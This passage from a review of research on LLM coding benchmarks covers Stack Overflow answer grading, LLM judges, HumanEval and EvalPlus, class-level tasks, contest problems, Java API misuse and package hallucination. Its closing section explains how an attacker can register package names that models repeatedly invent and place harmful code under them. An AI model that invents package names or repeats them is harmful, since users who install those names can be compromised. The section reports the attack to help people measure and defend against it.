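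Answers copied from Stack Overflow scored only 65.2%, so the 29 points missing from GPT-4's score are not all due to its mistakes. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than the people who wrote those answers, because they weren't answering the reworded questions or filling in templates. The fixed criteria agreed with human experts 85.1% of the time, compared with 77.8% for grading by GPT-4o.

Text similarity is the riskiest of the four methods. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, used it to compare GPT-3.5 Turbo with the smallest version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. They converted each generated answer and the accepted answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, a and b, and computed the cosine similarity:

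similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were significantly closer to the accepted ones than LLaMA-2's. Da Silva and colleagues treat this similarity as a measure of reliability, but a correct answer can look very different from the accepted one. Kabir and colleagues found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the human answer, while only 52% contained errors. So at least 26% of the answers were both different and correct, which is more than half of the correct ones.

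A later benchmark, *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), contains 5,529 questions about programming knowledge, most of them on the grammar of programming languages and the use of libraries. Its larger size helps when scores are close, because a two-point difference on InfiBench's 234 questions is only about five questions.

### A language model as the grader

Shah, Genc and Araci (2024), in *StackEval*, replaced the fixed criteria with an LLM judge. They assembled 925 Stack Overflow questions from January 2018 to September 2023, covering 25 programming languages, and a second set called StackUnseen with questions from September 2023 to May 2024. Each model answered each question once, at a temperature close to zero. The judge then compared the answer with the accepted one and gave it a score from 0 to 3:

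| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | Accurate and detailed, with useful extra guidance |
| 2 | Accurate enough for the user to proceed without more help |
| 1 | Partly correct, but with significant errors or gaps |
| 0 | Wrong, irrelevant or misleading |

The acceptance rate is the share of answers that score 2 or 3. This standard is more lenient than the one Kabir and colleagues used, because the judge's instructions allow small inaccuracies that don't affect whether the answer works.

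To test how reliable the judging was, Shah and colleagues had human experts grade answers to 136 of the questions. When given the accepted answer from Stack Overflow, the best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, agreed with the experts 84.4% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable. Without that reference, agreement fell to 78.3%, and it fell further, to 73.9%, when the model was also told to reason step by step.

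An error rate of about one in six would matter less if the judge were equally likely to be too strict and too lenient with every model. The acceptance rate a study reports is

reported rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f

where p is the true share of acceptable answers, s is the share of acceptable answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of unacceptable answers that it also accepts. Shah and colleagues give only the overall agreement, not s and f. But one of their models, OpenAI's o1-preview, reached an acceptance rate of 95.5%, which would be impossible if the judge rejected 15.6% of good answers and accepted 15.6% of bad ones. The highest possible rate would then be 84.4%. So at least on that model's answers, the judge must have been more lenient than this.

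If s were 98% and f were 30%, agreement on an equal mix of good and bad answers would be 84%. GPT-4's reported rate of 74.2% would then correspond to a true rate of 65%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 54.4% to 36%. The ranking would stay the same, but both models would look better than they are, and the reported gap between them would be 20 points when the true gap is 29.

Another worry is that a judge might favour its own answers. Shah and colleagues compared the scores six models gave themselves with those they received from the others. They found no significant self-preference when the judges had a reference answer. Without one, two of the six models showed a self-preference that was barely statistically significant. This is reassuring, although a non-significant result can't rule out a small bias.

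The two benchmarks agree that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, but they disagree about its successors:

| Model | InfiBench | StackEval (older questions) | StackUnseen (recent questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.5% | 54.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 74.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.4% | 88.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66.2% | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not listed | 89.5% | 76.3% |
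| o1-preview | Not listed | 95.5% | 83.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo scores 14 points higher than GPT-4 on StackEval but two points lower on InfiBench. The cause isn't clear. On InfiBench, Li and colleagues told the models to answer as briefly as possible when a question mainly needed a written explanation, and they cut off all answers at 1,024 tokens. On StackEval, Shah and colleagues gave no such instruction and allowed 2,048 tokens. If the newer models tended to write longer answers with several possible solutions, that could have helped them more on StackEval. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may favour certain styles of answer.

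### Recent questions or harder questions?

Every model in the table did worse on StackUnseen than on StackEval. Outdated knowledge must explain some of this. One StackUnseen question concerns Angular 17, a November 2023 release of a web framework. New projects in that version no longer contain `app.module.ts`, a file that programmers used to edit to add features. A model with a 2021 cutoff will probably generate instructions to edit the missing file.

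The recent questions may also be harder. Harder questions tend to reduce every model's odds, meaning the number of acceptable answers for each unacceptable one, by a similar factor, and the results fit that pattern. GPT-4's odds fell from 2.9 on the older questions to 0.73 on the recent ones, a factor of 3.9. The factor was 4.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4.6 for GPT-4 Turbo, 3.9 for GPT-4o and 4.3 for o1-preview. If outdated knowledge were the main cause, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with their 2021 cutoff, should have lost more than models with a 2023 cutoff. They didn't, but they had less of an advantage to lose, because about a third of the period covered by StackEval was already after their cutoff.

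Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception. It scored about the same as GPT-4 Turbo on the older questions but 15 points higher on the recent ones, and its odds fell by a factor of only 2.6. Its training data ran until April 2024 and so covered most of the StackUnseen period, while GPT-4 Turbo's ended in 2023. This suggests that models do worse on the newer questions because those questions are recent relative to their training data.

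A third possibility is that ChatGPT changed what people posted. Da Silva and colleagues found that the number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell 14%, from 674,425 in the five months before ChatGPT's release to 578,115 in the five months after it. If programmers stopped posting questions that ChatGPT could answer, the remaining questions would disproportionately be ones that OpenAI's models got wrong. Recent questions would then be harder for these models in particular, which could also explain Claude's smaller drop. The scores suggest that both recency and difficulty played a part, but they can't show how much each contributed.

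### Questions about a particular project

Stack Overflow questions have to make sense to strangers, but programmers at work also ask about their own project, where the answer depends on code that no outsider has written about. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) collects 15 such questions, five each for Java, Python and C++, from code reviews in 13 open-source projects.

One question is about a C++ map, which stores values under keys. Programmers can look up a value with `map.at(key)` or `map[key]`, and the question is whether the choice matters at one place in the code. It generally does, because if the key is missing, `at` reports an error while `[]` adds a new entry. In this program the key is never missing, but the choice still matters. The line is in a function marked `const`, which can't change the map, so `[]` wouldn't compile there.

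The marking scheme has seven points: two for stating that there is a difference, up to three for handling missing keys correctly and two for explaining the role of `const`. A textbook answer that warned about missing keys but didn't mention `const` would get three at most. Mohammed and colleagues spent an average of 12 person-hours on each marking scheme, which explains why there are only 15 questions.

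The researchers tested 20 models from 2025, three times per question. Grok 4 from xAI scored highest with 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 with 68.5% and GPT-5 with 67.8%. These differences mean little, as Grok 4 was significantly better than only the seven weakest models. Most of the points came from partial credit. No model got full marks in all three attempts on more than two questions, and on average the models' answers to 58.3% of the questions contained hallucinations (false or invented information). The models did better on questions about how a library behaves (63.7%) than on questions about the project's own code (55.0%). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weren't tested, and AI companies have since released stronger models, so the scores don't show how well the models available in late 2026 perform.

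Mohammed and colleagues graded the answers by hand because an LLM judge proved unreliable. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly. Three human graders reached 0.991, while the LLM judge reached 0.709, with errors of more than 20% in some cases. The human figure is exceptionally high because the graders were three of the researchers, working from very detailed marking schemes that their own team had written. Kabir and colleagues, with a less settled set of labels, started from a kappa (another measure of agreement) of only 0.45. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but clear rules seem to matter at least as much as having humans apply them.

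Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, got better results from LLM judges. They matched Stack Overflow questions to open-source Java projects and tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, on 482 of the questions. Both models then graded all the answers from 1 to 10 against the accepted ones. On a sample of 30 answers, the LLM judge agreed with two software engineers (kappa 0.77 and 0.87) about as well as the engineers agreed with each other (0.78).

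Even so, the choice of judge affected the result. On the questions that actually concerned the matched project, each model scored the other's answers higher on average than its own. GPT-4o gave Claude's answers an average of 7.21 and its own 7.08, while Claude gave GPT-4o's answers 6.77 and its own 5.88. The two judges' averages for the same Claude answers differed by 1.33 points.

The study is most useful for measuring how far scores drop after a model's training cutoff, although the disagreement between judges was larger than that drop. Alebachew and colleagues split each model's questions at the date they took to be its cutoff, which tests the effect of recency more directly than using one date for all models. Claude's average fell from 6.59 before the cutoff to 5.44 after it, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97. The disagreement doesn't undermine this finding as long as each judge was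 equally strict with older and newer questions.

Alebachew and colleagues used 1 June 2024 as GPT-4o's training cutoff, but the version they tested had a cutoff in 2023. Their "before" group therefore included at least half a year of questions that were not in GPT-4o's training data. If such questions lower the score, the true drop is probably larger than they measured.

They attribute the drop mainly to memorisation, and they found several answers that repeated the accepted one almost word for word. Some of these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. In one, the model used the distinctive phrase "Stateful Behaviour" in an answer about the testing tool WireMock, but that is also the title of a page in WireMock's documentation, so the model could have learned it without seeing the Stack Overflow answer.

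Alebachew and colleagues also let Claude search the project's source code. This raised its average score from 6.59 to 7.00 on questions from before the cutoff and from 5.44 to 5.68 on later ones, so the gap grew slightly. If Claude had lacked only information about the code, the search should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps the later questions were harder, or they depended on configuration and other software that the source code doesn't describe. When the researchers told Claude to ignore what it already knew, it averaged 6.12 with a search that followed the connections between parts of the program and 5.66 with a search for files with similar text.

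All of these studies graded a model's reply to a single message. *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, criticises InfiBench and StackEval for this and proposes tests with several rounds of conversation about real projects. In such a test, the C++ beginner could have replied that the program still crashed, giving ChatGPT another chance to find the faulty line.

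## Writing functions that pass tests

In the standard test of code writing, a model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. Software then runs the code against unit tests that the model hasn't seen. The solution counts as correct only if it passes every test.

### HumanEval

The best-known test of this kind is HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to measure Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. A version of this model powered GitHub Copilot, and OpenAI later reused the name Codex for its coding agent. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of the model's training code, already held solutions to many existing exercises.

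One of the problems, slightly shortened, looks like this:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Return the sum of the odd elements in even positions.
    solution([5, 8, 7, 1]) ==> 12
    """
```

Python counts positions from 0, so the even positions hold 5 and 7, which add up to 12. A model that counted from 1 would look at 8 and 1 and produce a function that returns 1. A correct continuation is:

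```python
    return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)
```

Here `lst[::2]` takes every second element, starting with the first, and `x % 2 == 1` keeps the odd ones. The grading software attaches this line to the header, calls the function with several lists and compares the results with the expected ones. It runs the code in an isolated environment in case the code does something harmful. The problems have 7.7 tests each on average.

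Codex passed the tests for this problem in 17% of attempts. It passed in 90% of attempts when asked to add 1 to every number in a list, and in 0.5% when asked to undo a function that shuffles the letters of a text in groups of three.

Chen and colleagues also used BLEU, a common measure of overlapping wording, to compare the answers with reference solutions, but incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

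### One answer or the best of several

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers passes the tests. To estimate it, researchers generate more than k answers, count how many pass, and calculate the probability that k answers picked at random from the full set would include at least one that passes.

Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. There are C(n, k) possible picks, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The probability of picking at least one success is therefore

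pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The score on the whole benchmark is the average of this value over all problems.

Suppose 3 of 10 answers pass. The formula then gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. Of the 252 ways to pick five answers, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92.

A simpler method treats 0.30 as the model's success rate and computes 1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 30%, its true pass@5 is 0.83. Batches of ten answers will contain three successes on average, but some will contain one and others five. Over many batches, the simpler method averages 0.76, while the formula averages the correct 0.83. The formula's estimate of 0.92 in the example is too high for this model, but its estimates for batches with fewer successes bring the average down.

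Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who asks once, while the higher figures apply to a user who can request several answers and tell which one works. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with a version of Codex that they had trained further on standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one answer, and for 77.5% at least one of 100 answers passed. When the researchers had to choose one of the 100 without running the tests, the best they could do was 44.5%, by taking the answer whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average, so most of the gain from 100 attempts came from having tests to sort them.

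### Two sets of scores for the same models

OpenAI's technical report of March 2023 gave HumanEval scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) ran the same problems and tests for *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* and got 73.2% and 88.4%.

The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI tested the base version of GPT-4, before it was trained on human feedback, while Liu and colleagues tested the models that the public used. Differences in prompt wording and exact model versions may also have contributed. GPT-4's two scores are 21 points apart, which is more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in either study (19 and 15 points). Comparing one model's score from one study with another model's score from a different study can therefore be very misleading.

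Liu and colleagues also sampled many answers per problem from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.8. Its pass@1 was 69.4% and its pass@10 was 88.6%. With a 69.4% chance on every problem, GPT-3.5 would have failed all ten attempts on fewer than one problem in 100,000. It actually failed all ten on about 11% of problems, so the failures were concentrated in certain problems. A user who gets a broken function may well get a working one by asking again, but after several failures another try is unlikely to help.

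### Eighty times as many tests

HumanEval's tests are few and simple, so Liu and colleagues built a system called EvalPlus to add more:

1. They gave GPT-3.5 the reference solution to each problem with a few of the existing test inputs, and asked it for difficult new ones. This produced about 30 inputs per problem.
2. A program picked one of these inputs at random and changed it in a way that suited its type. It might add 1 to a number, repeat part of a text or remove an item from a list, so that `[3, 2, 8]` became `[3, 2, 9]` or `[3, 8]`. The new input joined the pool, and the program could change it again. It aimed for 1,000 additional inputs per problem.
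3. For 83 of the problems, the researchers wrote rules about valid input, such as that a number must be positive. The software discarded inputs that broke these rules, since a function can't be blamed for mishandling something it was never meant to receive.
4. The software ran the model's code and the reference solution on every input. If the outputs differed, the model's code failed.

Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1 and called the extended benchmark HumanEval+. The 9.6 is higher than the original count of 7.7, apparently because a few problems check a function on about 100 random inputs.

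One of the errors it caught was in a function that should return the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Reduced to its essentials, GPT-3.5's answer was:

```python
shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
shared.sort()
return list(set(shared))
```

The first line finds the common elements and the second sorts them. The third turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, perhaps to remove duplicates, although there are none left. A Python set doesn't keep its elements in order, so this can undo the sorting.

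The old tests passed despite the mistake because of how Python stores small sets. The standard version of Python starts a set with eight slots and places a whole number according to its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4 and come out in order, so a test with the expected output `[2, 3, 4]` passed. But 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6. Liu and colleagues show that when the new tests called the function with two copies of `[6, 8, 1]`, it returned `[8, 1, 6]`. A programmer who tried the function on a few single-digit numbers could easily have missed the bug too.

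The table shows how many of the 164 problems each model solved with one answer, generated at a temperature of zero. The last two are open models based on Code Llama, a code model from Meta.

| Model | Original tests | With the added tests | Solutions newly found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 (88.4%) | 125 (76.2%) | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 120 (73.2%) | 104 (63.4%) | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 (73.2%) | 106 (64.6%) | 14 |
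| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 (71.3%) | 110 (67.1%) | 7 |

About one in seven of the solutions that had counted as correct, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alike, were wrong.

Weak tests can also rank models in the wrong order, because they may miss more of one model's mistakes than another's. On the original tests, 120 of GPT-3.5's solutions passed, compared with 117 of Phind-CodeLlama's. But 16 of those GPT-3.5 solutions failed the new tests, while only 7 of Phind-CodeLlama's did, which put Phind-CodeLlama ahead by 110 to 104.

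Liu and colleagues present this as a reversed ranking, but the reversal depends on how they sampled the answers. When they averaged over many answers per problem, Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of GPT-3.5 on the original tests (71.6% to 69.4%) and stayed ahead on the new ones, while WizardCoder-CodeLlama was behind on both. This comparison slightly favours the open models, because their scores are the best from four temperatures and GPT-3.5 was sampled at only one. The mechanism is real, but differences of three to six problems out of 164 are too small to show which model was better.

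Choosing the right tests mattered more than having hundreds of them. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced set with about 16 tests per problem, mostly by keeping the inputs that had exposed wrong answers from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it and GPT-3.5 scored 65.2%, both within two points of their scores on the full set.

The reference solutions had faults as well. Liu and colleagues found 18, which affected 11% of the problems: ten had wrong logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were very slow. One was meant to check whether a date is valid, and included this condition for rejecting a date:

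```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
```

HumanEval's own solution rejects any day above 30, whatever the month, because Python evaluates `and` before `or`. It therefore treats 31 December 1999 as an invalid date, and none of the original tests revealed the error. The C++ beginner on Stack Overflow made a very similar mistake.

### From functions to classes

HumanEval's solutions average 11.5 lines, and some problems are as simple as adding two numbers. Almost all of the functions are self-contained, unlike functions in real software, which tend to depend on the code around them.

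*ClassEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on whole classes instead. A class is a group of functions, called methods, that share data. One task is a vending machine that must track its stock and the money inserted. When a customer buys a Coke for $1.25, the method `purchase_item` must return the remaining balance and also reduce the number of Cokes from 10 to 9. If it doesn't reduce the number, its return value is still correct, but a later customer may be sold a Coke that is out of stock. ClassEval's tests therefore check the stored data as well as the return value. They call each method separately, then several in sequence.

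The benchmark has 100 Python classes with 412 methods, and took about 500 person-hours to write. The average solution is 46 lines long. The model receives a skeleton of the class, with a description and usually an example for each method, and fills in the code. In July 2023, according to *ClassEval*, the two models achieved these results:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval functions correct | 68.9% | 85.4% |
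| ClassEval methods correct | 50.4% | 62.8% |
| ClassEval classes fully correct, one attempt | 29.6% | 37.6% |
| ClassEval classes fully correct, best of five attempts | 36.0% | 42.0% |

Du and colleagues took the HumanEval scores from earlier research and measured the rest themselves.

The success rate drops from methods to classes partly because one wrong method makes the whole class fail. With about four methods per class and a 62.8% chance of getting each one right, GPT-4 would complete 0.628^4, or 16%, of the classes if the successes were independent. It completed more than twice as many because its errors were concentrated in some classes, leaving others entirely correct. The lower success rate on single methods is more informative, because it shows that they were harder to write than HumanEval's functions. Du and colleagues suggest that they were harder because most of them use the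 class's shared data or call each other.

Asking for one method at a time helped most of the weaker models, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best when they wrote the whole class at once.

Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of the failures. The vending machine skeleton printed in the paper sets up the stock as a list and the balance as a dictionary (a table of names and values), but the examples below it treat the stock as a dictionary and the balance as a number. *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes* (2026) cleaned up ClassEval's descriptions and tests and ran newer models on the cleaned version. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from late 2024, completed 47% of the classes in one go. When it wrote one method at a time, its score doubled from 23% on the original benchmark to 46% on the cleaned one. Nobody seems to have tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 on the cleaned version,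 so it is unclear how much the flaws lowered their scores.

### Contest problems

In HumanEval and ClassEval, the description says fairly directly what the code should do. Contest problems also require the programmer to find a method, and it has to be fast enough. OpenAI tried both models on problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews:

| LeetCode level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
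|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| Medium | 8 of 80 | 21 of 80 |
| Hard | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

GPT-4 solved two and a half times as many of the easy and medium problems as GPT-3.5, a much larger advantage than on HumanEval. It still failed three quarters of the medium ones.

In *Humans are Still Better than ChatGPT*, Koubaa, Qureshi and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 102 problems from five editions of IEEEXtreme, an annual contest in which teams of up to three students program for 24 hours. They asked for solutions in Python, Java and C++. If a solution failed, they reported the failure to ChatGPT and tried again, up to seven times. Each problem is worth up to 100 points, depending on how many hidden tests the program passes.

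GPT-3.5 averaged 9.1 points in Python, 11.5 in Java and 7.7 in C++, compared with 44.5 for human teams. It scored zero in 72% of cases. Its scores correlated only weakly (0.21) with how hard the problems were for people, so programmers couldn't rely on their own sense of difficulty to predict where it would fail.

The human average doesn't quite represent a typical programmer, because contestants chose to enter, worked in teams, could concentrate on the problems they liked and had a whole day. But GPT-3.5 received repeated feedback and still scored only about a quarter of the human average in its best language.

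Koubaa and colleagues tried GPT-4 on only six of the study's problems, in Python. Both models scored zero on four of them. On "Counting Molecules", GPT-4 got 70 points and GPT-3.5 got 65. On "Painter's Dilemma", GPT-4 got 100 and GPT-3.5 got zero. GPT-4 averaged 28 points across the six, compared with 11 for GPT-3.5 and 59 for the human teams, but "Painter's Dilemma" accounts for nearly all of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had improved only on specific types of problems. Six problems are too few to support that conclusion, and OpenAI's results on 166 LeetCode problems suggest a broader improvement.

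### The tests in 2026

HumanEval no longer distinguishes between leading models. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August, these models score at least 95% on both HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of 974 short Python tasks, and most of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmarks.

The scores had stopped being a good guide some time before that. *simple evals*, a public collection of OpenAI's own test results that the company stopped updating in July 2025, includes these figures for HumanEval:

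| Model | HumanEval |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90.2% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 94.5% |
| o3, high setting | 88.4% |
| o4-mini, high setting | 99.3% |

OpenAI's o3 outperformed o4-mini on some other tests in the same collection, including one of difficult science questions. On HumanEval it was 11 points behind o4-mini and level with the score that Liu and colleagues had measured for GPT-4 two years earlier. Presumably o3 was better than GPT-4 at writing short functions. The format of its answers or the wording of the prompt may have lowered its score, and *simple evals* includes a warning that results are sensitive to prompting. o4-mini's score of 99.3% also calls for some caution, because the problems and their solutions have been public since 2021 and may be in the training data.

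HumanEval+ has become outdated too. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, uses it and the sixth version of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems labelled by release date, only as a link to older research. Most attention has moved to benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real project. The most popular version of SWE-bench is also nearly solved, with a top score of 97% in September 2026.

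Tests of longer or less familiar code have stayed useful for longer. BigCodeBench tests whether models can write functions that combine many different libraries. *Vibe Coding* reports that the best models score around 60% on it, compared with 97% for humans. Such figures can be out of date, since someone has to rerun the benchmark after each new model is released.

*ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to ClassEval. Language models built most of it by combining classes from recent GitHub projects into new ones, then writing the tests and reference solutions. The 300 tasks average more than 100 lines and about nine methods. Qwen3-480B, an open model from Alibaba, did best when writing each class in one go, with 45.6% of classes fully correct. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 44.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached 27.9%.

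GPT-5.1's result is strange, because a far smaller Qwen model reached 40.5%. The prompt explains part of the gap, since GPT-5.1's score rose to 37.3% when the researchers had it first write the methods that others depend on. All these models date from 2025, so the results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is coordinating methods within a class, citing Qwen3-480B, which got 84.2% of the methods right but only 45.6% of the classes. As with ClassEval, that gap alone doesn't show a problem with coordination, because nine independent methods with an 84.2% success rate would all be right only 21% of the time. Their analysis of 500 partly correct classes is better evidence. In 38% of them, the main fault was a broken connection, such as one method storing a value as `_session_id` and another trying to read `session_id`. But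 in 56% it was ordinary faulty logic, such as a forgotten case. Only 0.6% had syntax errors.

Rahman (2025) argues that hand-made class tasks are still simpler than real software, which has intricate dependencies, and proposes testing models on classes from open-source projects instead.

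## Faults that tests miss: misused libraries, invented packages and insecure code

Unit tests usually run on a machine where nothing else is going wrong. Code can pass them all and still fail in use because the disk is full, the program has been running for a month, or somebody has sent it input designed to break it. Adding more test inputs doesn't help much. EvalPlus gave each function hundreds of inputs but compared only the outputs, and a function that leaves a file open returns the same output as one that closes it. To find such faults, researchers compare code with a library's rules, look up the packages it depends on, or attack it.

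### Breaking a library's rules

Operating systems limit how many files a program can keep open at once, so a Java program should close every file it opens. A server that opens a file for each visitor and never closes any will work during testing but may stop working after a few thousand visits. Kabir and colleagues counted misused libraries among ChatGPT's code errors, but they were looking for code that didn't do what it was supposed to do.

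Zhong and Wang (2024), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, looked for API misuse, which is code that may do its job but breaks the rules for using a function. Their benchmark, RobustAPI, has 41 such rules and 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 Java functions, for tasks such as writing to a file or getting an item from a list. Some rules require a check before the call, some require calls in a certain order, and some require a `try` block, which tells Java what to do if an error occurs. The prompts named the function to use but gave no advice on using it safely.

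The checker doesn't run the code. It converts it into a syntax tree, a structured outline of the program, lists the calls and blocks in order, and compares the list with the rule. One of the paper's examples, reduced to its essentials, reads from a file:

```java
try {
    RandomAccessFile f = new RandomAccessFile("a.json", "r");
    f.read(buffer);
} catch (Exception e) {
    e.printStackTrace();
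}
```

| Usage rule | Generated code |
|---|---|
| Start of `try` block | Start of `try` block |
| | Open the file |
| Read | Read |
| Close | Missing |
| End of block | End of block |
| Start of `catch` block | Start of `catch` block |
| | Print the error |
| End of block | End of block |

The checker finds the longest sequence that the two lists share. Here that sequence contains five of the rule's six steps, so the checker reports a misuse.

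Zhong and Wang's corrected version closes the file inside the `try` block, right after reading it. That satisfies the checker, but if the read fails, Java jumps to the `catch` block and the file stays open. Since 2011, Java has had a safer form, `try (RandomAccessFile f = ...)`, which closes the file however the block ends. Applied literally, the rule would count this safer code as a misuse because the word `close` doesn't appear in it.

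The table shows the share of answers with a misuse. In two of the three settings, the prompt included a worked example.

| Example in the prompt | GPT-3.5, all answers | GPT-3.5, compilable answers | GPT-4, all answers | GPT-4, compilable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 68.8% |
| A different function | 62.0% | 68.1% | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| The same function, used correctly | 31.1% | 38.6% | 49.2% | 54.4% |

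The paper's headline figure, misuse in 62% of GPT-4's code, covers all answers to prompts without an example. It isn't directly comparable with the 31% misuse rate that earlier research, cited by Zhong and Wang, found in code examples from Stack Overflow answers, because Zhong and Wang kept only questions whose Stack Overflow answer contained a misuse. The human answers would therefore have a misuse rate of 100% on this benchmark. GPT-4 gave compilable code without a misuse for 28% of these questions.

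It is also debatable whether a short example should meet the standards of finished software. Someone who asks how to write text to a file mostly wants to see the call, and error handling can make it harder to find. The right response to an error also depends on the rest of the program, which the model hasn't seen. But beginners paste examples into real programs and may not know what is missing.

It is reasonable to judge an omission by whether the programmer would notice it. The Java compiler rejects code that ignores certain errors, including most of those that arise when opening a file, so programmers will often notice a missing `catch`. The compiler doesn't reject code for a missing `close`. RobustAPI counts both as misuse, so the 62% figure doesn't show how many of the faults the compiler would miss.

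One of the paper's examples shows how this classification can go wrong. Asked to write text to a file, GPT-3.5 first produced code that opened the file, wrote to it and closed it, but didn't catch errors. Zhong and Wang class this as misuse. After being shown an example of correct use, GPT-3.5 added the `catch` but dropped the `close`, and they class the result as correct. Java normally holds a short text in memory until the program closes the file, so the second version may well leave the file empty. The paper lists data loss as the consequence of misusing this function.

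GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 in every setting, partly because more of its answers contained code that the checker could examine (90% against 79% without an example). If GPT-4 had misused functions in that code at GPT-3.5's rate, its overall misuse rate would still have been 57%, so this explains about 7 of the 12 points between them. The remaining 5 points may arise because a more capable model reproduces typical code more faithfully. Models learn from published code, much of which skips the checks, and the prompt included no instruction to write anything better.

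Giving the models a correct example reduced misuse a lot, especially for GPT-3.5. Stating the rules in words didn't have this effect. Among GPT-3.5's compilable answers, the misuse rate was 65.0% with the rules in the prompt and 63.0% without them.

There seem to be no RobustAPI results for models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether this fault has become less common. The nearest recent figure is for Rails, a framework for building web applications. Ruby on Rails (2026) reports a "Rails API recall" of 35% for Claude Opus 5, the best model on its leaderboard, but this is not a misuse rate.

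### Packages that don't exist

Python and JavaScript programmers rely heavily on packages, which are bundles of code that others have published in a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). A command such as `pip install pandas` downloads one. Package hallucination occurs when a model recommends a package that isn't in the registry.

Usually the install command fails and the user wastes a few minutes. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name, so an attacker who notices that a model keeps inventing the same name can register it and upload harmful code. Users who then follow the model's advice get no error message, and checking that the package exists no longer protects them.

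Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how the security researcher Bar Lanyado tried this with a harmless package. Several models' answers to 2,500 programming questions repeatedly included invented packages, one of them `huggingface-cli`. Lanyado published the harmless package under that name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems that copy or scan new packages probably account for some of these downloads, so the number of people who were fooled is unknown.

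*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) measured how often models recommend packages that don't exist. The researchers gave 16 models popular Stack Overflow questions and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples. They compared the recommended packages with the package registries' lists from January 2024.

| Model | Invented packages |
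|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% |
| GPT-4 | 4.05% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.76% |
| Best open model (DeepSeek, 1 billion parameters) | 13.63% |
| Average of open models | 21.7% |

These percentages are shares of package names. If a project needs five packages and each name has a 4.05% chance of being invented, the chance that at least one is invented is 19%. But invented names probably cluster in unusual tasks, which would make the chance lower for an ordinary project.

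Package names can't always be read from the code, because the name in a program's `import` line can differ from the package's name. For example, `import cv2` loads a package called `opencv-python`. Only 7% of the outputs included an install command, so Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code required and which ones the original task would require. Some of the invented names may therefore come from these follow-up questions and have no counterpart in the code. The method clearly affects the measured rate, since Lanyado's earlier test found rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4.

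Invented package names often recurred. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. The repeated names are the useful ones for an attacker, who can find them by asking the model the same questions as its users. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so most weren't simple misspellings, and 9% were real JavaScript packages.

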